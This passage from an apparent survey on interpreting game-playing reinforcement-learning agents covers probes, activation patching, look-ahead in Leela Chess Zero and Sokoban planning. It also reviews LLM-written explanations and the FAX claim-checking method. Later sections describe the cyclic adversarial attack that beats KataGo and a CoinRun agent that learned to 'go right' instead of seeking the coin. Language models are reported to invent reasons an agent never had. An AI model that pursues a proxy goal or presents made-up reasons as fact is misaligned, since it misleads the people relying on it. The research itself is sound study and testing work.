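| Training run | Berlin defence | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
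| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Someone who studied only the second network might report that AlphaZero had found the Berlin defence superior, which would be true of that network but not of two others. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the replies, so chance early in training may have determined which one each network preferred.

Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. To avoid this, McGrath and colleagues compressed each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without human labels. One pattern in the third layer counts how many opposing pieces can move to each square. But most patterns in later layers remain unexplained, and those are the ones that would interest anyone looking for concepts people don't know.

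### Information that the agent may not use

A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on what the agent does. For example, a probe can read the number of pieces on the board from every layer of AlphaZero, even before training, because the count is easy to work out from the input. The probe's success does not show whether the count influences AlphaZero's moves.

A probe may also be detecting something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. If a Pong agent tracked only the opponent's paddle, a probe fitted to ordinary games would still predict the ball's height accurately, because the paddle follows the ball. Testing the probe on more ordinary games would not reveal the mistake. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

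One response is to test whether the agent can act on the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this with an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. They used nine concepts that human players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

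For each concept, the study fitted probes to 2,500 artificial boards. The boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the relevant ones were scattered. The study also tested the agent's play on 100 boards, and on most of them the agent had to give the correct reply or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use every concept that helps to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still made pointless moves in about 25% of the relevant tests. The probes were also less accurate at detecting the dead-cell concepts.

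The agent generally started to pass the tests before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the tree search found the concepts first, and that the network learned them later as it was trained to match the search's choices. A researcher who probed only the network partway through training could have missed a tactic the full agent was already using.

However, Lovering and colleagues did not show that the two sets of results are linked. They did not change the network's representation of a bridge, or check whether the agent and the probe made mistakes on the same boards. They also note that the agent could pass all the connection tests by following one general rule, to interrupt a chain that is about to win.

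### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

Some concepts are easier to read from a network's early layers than from its later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found this in a chess program built as a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. The program learned from Stockfish's evaluations, not by reinforcement learning, and plays without search. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Their best probes were about 80–85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50–65% accurate at layer 15 of 18.

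Lomasov and colleagues conclude that representations become more "alien" in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues found a similar fall in how well threats and material could be read from AlphaZero's later layers, and offer a simpler explanation. Those layers may have already used the information and discarded it, or may store it in a form that a linear formula cannot read. The network only has to output a move, so it need not keep every feature it used in a readable form.

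Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three types of probe. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but in their results the falls range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. They take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts.

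The fall could also come from the probe, which was fitted to ordinary chess and may have learned to detect something that accompanies knight outposts only there. When the researchers fitted one type of probe (logistic regression) to Chess960 positions alone, it did even worse on all six concepts. A failure to transfer from ordinary chess can't explain that result, but a shortage of training positions could. The network's game results are better evidence that its skill is narrow. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but is closer to amateur level at Chess960.

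### Changing the activations

To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, researchers can change the activations that seem to carry it and let the rest of the network run as usual. They can set the activations to zero, add a concept vector to them, or replace them with activations from another position (activation patching). If the interpretation is right, the agent's behaviour should change in a specific way that the researchers can predict.

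Changing activations avoids a difficulty with changing the board. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so this edit changes two concepts at once. But McGrath and colleagues point out that the new combination of activations may be so unlike anything the network normally produces that later layers give meaningless results. A drop in performance is therefore weak evidence for an interpretation. Researchers also need to show that similar changes elsewhere in the network do less harm, or that the agent does something specific that they predicted from the interpretation.

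OpenAI's *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) tested an interpretation of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. The researchers had identified features inside the agent's network that seemed to detect particular hazards. When they edited the network to make it blind to a chosen hazard, the agent ran into that hazard more often, as expected if the interpretation was right.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

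Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program similar to AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its network looks ahead without tree search. They studied a 15-layer transformer trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares.

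In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The sacrifice looks bad to anyone who doesn't see the checkmate. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, then information stored at h4 should affect the probability it assigns to the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board.

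They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the activations at the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. These 61 exclude the square the first piece moves to and the one where the board was altered.

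If the network looks ahead, information about the later move also has to reach the square of the first move. One attention head in layer 12 appeared to carry it there. The head's links between squares form a table of 4,096 numbers, and Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the one linking the later move's square to the first move's. This cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect. In most puzzles the single link mattered less, so the network probably has other routes.

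Another experiment tested whether the network takes account of what the later move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose links follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In a puzzle like the example, they would block the rook heads from passing on information from h4, which should hide the consequences of having a rook there. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested this way. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

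Finally, they fitted a probe to predict the square of the player's next move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A probe alone can't show that a network uses the information it contains, but the interventions had already shown that information at that square affects the choice. Cruz (2025) followed up on this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and identified more heads involved in look-ahead in the same network.

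The evidence comes from puzzles chosen to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also examined only the best line of play, so they can't say whether the network compares several lines.

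### Correct moves that the final layers discard

Leela's network sometimes works out a sacrifice but doesn't play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same network by skipping the contributions of its later layers and reading off which move it would rank highest at that point. In one puzzle, the network first ranks queen moves highest, then greedy captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move. The correct knight sacrifice ranks highest only at the end.

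In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but later falls behind another move. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

With so many layers, one might rank the correct move first by chance. Most of the correct moves are also checks or captures, which early layers tend to rank highly anyway. But in 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last component of the last layer. Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. In one of them, cutting the single link in layer 12 lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still affecting the output, but not enough to determine the move.

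Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept c, such as king safety:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(s′) − c(s)].

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. If a layer gives 80% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 20% to one that lowers it by 30, then Δc is 8 − 6 = 2. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

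They then altered the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. If caution was the cause, the network should now play the moves it had dropped. With the change at layer 13, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

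This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the 71.7% would on its own. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it did more than restore moves the network had already found. The answer to a chess puzzle is often a sacrifice or an attack, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves will help it solve many puzzles, whatever its reason for missing them.

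A correct description of the look-ahead mechanism can therefore lead to a wrong prediction of the network's own move. The full Leela program adds search, so it can still find the forgotten moves if it searches for long enough.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that has no search program and no built-in model for simulating the effects of its actions. But its network has some time to compute, because it processes each state three times before choosing an action.

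Agents of this type behave as if they plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had already shown that these agents do better when given extra computing time. But Bush and colleagues point out that mechanisms other than planning could produce the same behaviour, so they looked for plans inside the network.

The researchers defined two concepts for each square of the grid. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either can also take the value "never". These concepts describe the agent's future actions, so the researchers had to let each episode finish before they could label the squares.

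Each probe predicted what would happen at a square from only the 32 activations at the corresponding place in one layer, so it had just 160 weights for the five possible answers. These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the raw game. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares helped only slightly, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Because "never" is the right answer for many squares, the researchers used a score that counts all five answers equally.

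When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole level as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. The paths also changed as the network computed. In one level, the network started with an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Other paths grew several at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.

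The researchers then altered the activations that represented the plan, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen. This is evidence that the agent uses what the arrows represent, because altering a mere by-product should not have changed its behaviour. It is stronger evidence than a fall in performance, because damage to the network is unlikely to make an agent carry out a particular different plan.

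### When it is right to say that an agent plans

Predicting an agent's future moves from its activations isn't enough to show that the agent plans. In the corridor from the first section, an agent that always walks right will pass through cells 5, 6 and 7 after cell 4. A probe that reads the agent's position can predict all three, but the agent doesn't need a plan to take each step.

Bush and colleagues propose that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The corridor agent meets none of these conditions. For their Sokoban agent, the probes provide good evidence of the first condition and the interventions provide good evidence of the third. The evidence for the second is weaker because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent drops or improves a bad route. They also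 found that the plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time, which fits their account but could have another cause.

Leela's network meets part of this standard. It represents a future move, and information about that move and its consequences affects the first move. But planning in the stronger sense would include choosing between alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. The forgotten puzzles also show that a plan may influence an agent's action without determining it, so the third condition can be met to different degrees in different positions.

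A plan for one level doesn't apply to the next, so it is not yet a strategy. The Sokoban agent's planning method is more general. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and note that it differs from the planning methods commonly used in reinforcement learning. They based this description on inspecting examples, so it is less certain than their finding that the plans affect the agent's actions.

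## Explanations in words and checking their claims

Saliency maps, decision trees and probes all produce results that someone has to interpret. Researchers now use large language models to interpret these results and explain them in plain English. Some give the language model a record of the agent's play, and others let it call explanation tools and describe the results. The written explanation may be easier to read than a heat map, but it can also contain errors that a heat map can't, such as a reason the agent never had.

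### Summaries written from records of play

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), mentioned earlier as *From Actions to Words*, recorded 50 episodes by each of seven agents in small grid worlds. Hand-written rules turned each observation and action into a phrase such as "turn left", and the language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the whole record. The summary for an agent that could see only nearby cells described a habit of following the right-hand wall. Another agent acted at random, and its summary called the behaviour unstructured. This was a useful control because a language model could easily have made up a strategy.

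Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the machine-written summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the machine-written summaries. For one agent, everyone who assessed it rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path". Neither the record nor the video could have shown such a check, because both contain only what the agent saw and did. For the same reason, the students could judge only whether a summary fitted the behaviour they had watched, and more than one rule can fit the same behaviour, as in the corridor.

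Admoni and colleagues also compared the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study with 192 participants. Three quarters thought the text was better for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But participants given text did not do significantly better than those given HIGHLIGHTS clips at matching a summary to one of three videos of different agents. One participant had noticed the agent making odd turns and wrote, "The summary explains why." The record contained no reasons, so any reason in the summary was the language model's guess.

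### Language models that call explanation tools

A language model with access to the agent can gather better evidence than a record of play provides. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five copies of GPT-4.1 separate jobs, such as choosing a tool, writing code for it and explaining the output. Their agent controls two pumps that keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right level. A user can ask which inputs mattered to a decision, what reward the agent expects, or what would happen if it acted more conservatively.

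Given a few examples, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The researchers assessed the truth of the written answers only by discussing examples. An answer can also repeat a tool's output exactly and still be wrong, because the output itself may be wrong. For questions about inputs, the system uses a version of SHAP, one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

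Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a surrogate decision tree instead of SHAP. They train the tree to imitate the agent, find the path that leads to the agent's action, and give that path to a language model. In one test environment, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. When the engineer steps east, it may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. If the path tests only whether rooms have been explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

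An expert scored 20 explanations for each type of situation. For a policy that explores first, in states where the agent's purpose was ambiguous, the language model's explanations identified the strategy in 90% of cases when it received the path, and in none when it received a sample of the agent's states and actions instead. Even with the path, it named the agent's exact goal in only 35% of these cases. For a policy that clears rubble first, in states where the agent had a short-term goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the sample.

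Zhang and colleagues wrote these policies by hand, so they knew the correct explanations. With a trained agent, nobody would know them, and the language model might present the tree's reason as the agent's. Readers may not catch such mistakes, since Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggle to recognise invented facts.

### True of the game but not of the agent

Language models are trained on a lot of text about popular games, so they can give a plausible reason for a move without any evidence about the agent. Their statements about the game itself are also often wrong. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) splits machine-written chess commentary into single claims and checks them against chess engines and experts' notes. Without tools, GPT-5.4 was wrong in 22.0% of its claims, and smaller open models were wrong in more than 40%. Tools made the commentary substantially more accurate,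 but all the models still left out many of the strategic and tactical ideas that experts mentioned.

Chess commentary can also be fluent but inaccurate. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), experienced players rated commentary that GPT-4o wrote with help from a chess engine. It averaged 0.85 for fluency but only 0.43 for correctness. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the players rated correctness on a coarser scale.

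A chess engine can check whether a knight is pinned, but that check does not show that AlphaZero moved because of the pin. Commentary could therefore be entirely correct about the chess and still be wrong about why the agent made the move. A researcher has to test the agent itself to check a claim about its reasons.

### Three agents in Crafter

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, a separate project from TalkToAgent, built such tests into the writing of explanations. They trained three agents with different rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to sleep. Diamond Seeker's rewards emphasise achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earns rewards for carrying more items, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two of these agents may take the same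 action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of Crafter is not enough to explain either of them.

Each agent receives a description of the nearby map, its inventory, its health and other facts, which the researchers can edit through 104 named features. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the agent does something, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword. Eleven are about what would happen after a change, ten are about when the agent would do something, such as sleep, and ten are about its plans.

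To score an explanation, a second language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the scenario's state and the action the agent should take after the edit. The researchers then run the agent on each edited state. If âᵢ is the predicted action for the edited state sᵢ′, and π(sᵢ′) is the action the agent takes, the score is

(1/5) Σ 1[âᵢ = π(sᵢ′)],

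where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two correct predictions out of five give a score of 0.4. The second language model chooses the tests, but the agent's behaviour determines whether the predictions are right.

### Checking the stone-pickaxe claim

In this procedure, called FAX, a language model calls explanation tools and writes a draft. The model can use SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS, a counterfactual search, and a tool that edits the state and reruns the agent. FAX checks the draft before anyone reads it.

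It first splits the draft into claims that a test could contradict. In the paper's example, the draft claims that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. This sounds plausible because a Crafter player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron.

Next, the language model lists the evidence for each claim. The iron claim might come from a high SHAP score or from the language model's knowledge of the game. FAX treats neither as sufficient, and also checks whether the claim contradicts the observed state, for example by calling an item missing when it is in the inventory.

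The language model then plans a test whose result the claim predicts. For example, it could remove the iron-related features from the state. If the claim is right, the agent should then do something other than make the pickaxe. The language model may run up to three tests per claim, using only state edits and counterfactuals. Kim and colleagues call these tools inherently faithful because they show what the agent does when someone runs it.

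If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted. If the agent's action changes as predicted, FAX marks the claim as corroborated, and if the edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous, it marks the claim as inconclusive. The final explanation keeps corroborated claims, removes or rewrites refuted ones, and omits inconclusive ones or states them cautiously. Atrey and colleagues proposed the same kind of test for saliency maps, but a person had to design each experiment.

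The wording of a claim affects what the test can establish. Suppose the agent makes a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials, because doing so often led to iron during training. It would still make one after the edit, so FAX would reject the claim. The rejection is correct if the claim means that iron in the current state triggered the decision, but iron may still be the reason the agent acquired the habit.

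### What the checks changed

Kim and colleagues compared FAX with several alternatives, running each three times on every scenario. The dashboard in the table shows the raw output of every tool except the state editor. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model, no tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
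| Language model, free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with reflection instead of checking | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Access to tools hardly improved the language model's predictions. Its explanations without tools were almost perfectly fluent, yet only 14% of the predictions based on them were right. A language model assigned the informativeness scores. It was told to ignore whether the explanation was true and to judge how well a user would feel able to predict the agent, so these scores are not evidence of accuracy either.

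FAX also rewrites its draft after checking it, and the rewriting alone might have explained the improvement. To test this, Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on what to keep, revise or remove in the same drafts, without running any tests. The score was 0.18 both before and after reflection. In the same round of scoring, FAX reached 0.40 and beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. The same FAX explanations scored 0.46 in the main results, so the choice of test questions alone changed the score by 0.06.

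Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The second language model can misread a true statement or make a poor prediction from it, so Kim and colleagues warn against treating 0.46 as the share of true statements in an explanation. When a smaller model made the predictions, FAX scored 0.28 and the best alternative scored 0.17.

The researchers list several other limitations. They did not test whether people predict the agents' behavior better after reading the explanations, and they tried only one game and one family of language models (Qwen3). FAX processed about 2.6 times as much text as the version without checking. It also requires a state that researchers can edit and an agent they can run on demand.

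### Edited states in both the check and the score

The check and the score both involve changing the state and running the agent, so FAX is scored on the same kind of question it has already used to check its claims. Suppose the final explanation includes the finding that the agent still makes the pickaxe when the iron is gone. The second language model can then propose removing the iron, predict that the agent will make the pickaxe, and score a point without having learned anything more general about the agent.

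Kim and colleagues recognised this problem in a separate experiment on classifiers that predict outcomes from tables of data, where they gave only 0.3 of a point for predictions that copied an edit stated in the explanation. Their scoring rule for Crafter has no such discount, so the gap between FAX and the other methods may partly reflect repeated test results.

FAX also ran the agent more often than the other methods did. Kim and colleagues concede that they did not test a method that had the same number of extra runs but didn't direct them at particular claims. The reflection experiment rules out rewriting as the cause of the improvement, but it doesn't separate the benefit of checking claims from the benefit of more information about the agent.

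Still, an accurate report of an edited state does describe the agent, which the unchecked explanations usually failed to do. But every test state is an edited version of the one in the question, so a high score is little evidence that the explanation holds in the rest of the game. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states that does not depend on the explanation. If those states came from other episodes, they would also test whether the explanation holds more generally.

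### What simulatability measures

Kim and colleagues' score is a form of simulatability. To define simulatability exactly, let h(s, E) be the action that a reader predicts in state s after reading explanation E, and let D be the set of new states, with a probability for each. Simulatability is then

Sim(E) = P[h(s, E) = π(s)], with s drawn from D.

Simulatability depends on the reader and the test states as well as on the explanation. If a reader given the explanation correctly predicts 80 of the agent's 100 actions, simulatability is 0.80. If the same reader would have predicted 75 correctly without the explanation, the explanation added only 0.05.

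The experiment on classifiers shows how much prior knowledge can contribute to a score. A language model with no access to the classifiers wrote explanations that scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70 and guessing would score 0.5. One classifier predicted diabetes, for example, and a language model can guess that high glucose raises the prediction. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The language model's score fell to 0.60 in their table (0.68 in their text), while FAX scored 0.71.

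In Crafter, the second language model also derives the test states from the explanation's claims, so the score measures whether the explanation's predictions are right, not how much of the agent's behaviour it covers. An explanation that stated only that the agent sleeps when exhausted could score 1.

Simulatability can also be high when the stated reason is false, as with the chess network in the first section that responded to a missing knight and not to castling. The castling explanation would fail only if D included enough positions with one of these features but not the other.

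### Reasonable tests that disagree

Other criteria concern the inputs that are important according to an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several of these criteria for prediction models, but they could also apply to the probability an agent gives to a move.

Sufficiency measures how far the model's score for its original output falls when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those inputs are removed, and a large fall is good. Infidelity applies when an explanation gives each input a number. It measures the gap between the output changes calculated from those numbers and the actual changes when inputs are altered, and a low value is good.

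Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four inputs whose score is 20 when all are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, each ranking a different pair of inputs highest.

| Inputs ranked highest | Fall when only these remain | Fall when these are removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
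| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 | 28 |

The first explanation, which gives the exact effect of removing each input, does best on infidelity. The second does best on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The model is not especially unusual, since adding an input never lowers its score. The criteria give different results because the model's score depends on combinations of inputs, and no amount of extra data about the model would resolve the difference.

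The same problem can affect FAX. Suppose an agent leaves its king in place because of two guards, as in the Shapley example. An explanation that names one guard passes a test of sufficiency, but FAX could mark the claim as refuted. A further test removing both guards would reveal the dependence, if the language model ran that test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness alone does not determine which criterion to use, because the same explanation can be read as making different claims. The choice has to depend on what the explanation is for. A player who wants to copy a strategy needs to know which features of a position are enough to justify the move. A safety researcher who wants to prevent a behaviour needs to know which features it depends on, including any that could still produce it after another is removed.

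## When the agent's own strategy is unsound

A player who wants to copy a strategy also needs it to work, and tests of faithfulness don't check whether it does. During training, an agent learns what earns reward against particular opponents, in particular levels and under a particular simulator's rules. Its strategy may fail when any of these changes.

### How a novice-level program beats KataGo

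In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, so much of the skill is in judging which groups can survive. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Professionals and amateurs use it to analyse their games, so many people already treat its judgements as advice.

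Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network, without using the network's weights directly. The researchers started the training against weak early versions of KataGo and brought in stronger ones as the adversary improved.

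The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary found the cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the encirclement took more than 100 moves, and a person who had played for only a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

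The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network at the time. Visits are the simulations in KataGo's search for each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. More search helps, but not reliably. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits. Even on high-end consumer hardware, ten million visits take more than an hour per move.

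The adversary is otherwise a poor player. It lost to a novice on the team, and ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo trained against copies of itself that shared its blind spot and so rarely punished the mistake.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He beat another program, Leela Zero, with the same attack.

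Pelrine extracted a strategy from a trained agent, and it worked against programs the agent had not trained against. But it fails against most human players, who see the trap. Whether the strategy is sound depends on the opponent, and the same is true of KataGo's own play.

### What KataGo gets wrong about rings

To locate the error, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but left the game almost the same, including which groups could survive and which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. In one comparison, the network's activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but diverged sharply in a few places at layer 26. Extra training on ring positions changed the activations in a similar way to breaking the ring, which suggests that those parts of the network are involved in the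 mistake.

The weakness was known before the attack. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where he writes as lightvector. He had also tested other Go programs for it. Wu has suggested that such networks learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

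Suppose a researcher had studied KataGo's self-play games before anyone knew about the weakness, and extracted the rule "a large group surrounding a dead one needs no defence". The rule might describe KataGo's choices accurately and hold in thousands of new games. A probe for group safety could also reproduce KataGo's estimate perfectly, including the error. The reader could not tell from either result that a novice-level opponent could refute the rule.

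The attack's win rates overstate the danger to a human player, because people can usually see when a ring needs defending. The attack does show that a record of beating strong opponents can't guarantee that a particular piece of advice is sound, especially when those opponents would never have tested it. It doesn't show that KataGo's openings or other judgements are bad.

### Defences and new attacks

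KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The resulting networks beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The second defence alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the vulnerability.

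| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
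| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. This mistake differs from the one with rings, and it appeared only because the researchers deliberately started training some adversaries from an early version that did not yet use the cyclic attack.

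The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when the defended program had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took few resources. But the defended programs did not learn a general rule about rings, and they lost to attacks that used slightly different rings, although people find all the versions about equally easy to handle. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause.

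*ResTNet* (2024) combines transformer layers with the type of layer KataGo uses, and reports that this significantly reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from an average of 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

The strongest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and there seem to be no later published attacks, so it is unclear how vulnerable the 2026 networks are. KataGo now supports transformers, but the results above give little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness. Shin Jin-seo's recent handicap win over KataGo doesn't show whether the weakness remains, since he apparently did not use such an attack.

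### The coin that was always on the right

An agent can also learn a bad strategy without any opponent, by relying on a regularity in its training levels. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin.

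The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its reward had been correct throughout. The training levels gave it no reason to prefer "get the coin" to "go right", and "go right" may have been easier to learn.

Counting coins could have hidden the problem, because the agent might have seemed to be looking for coins and sometimes failing. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a moved coin is often on the way. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept running right past it.

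Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimated value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A gradient map of the value function highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw only the map might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin, because the map highlighted the coin too.

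Even a correct account of the value function would have given the wrong strategy. The value function was highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall, which suggests that the agent was trying to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy was to "go right", even though stopping at the wall would have kept the agent where the value function was highest.

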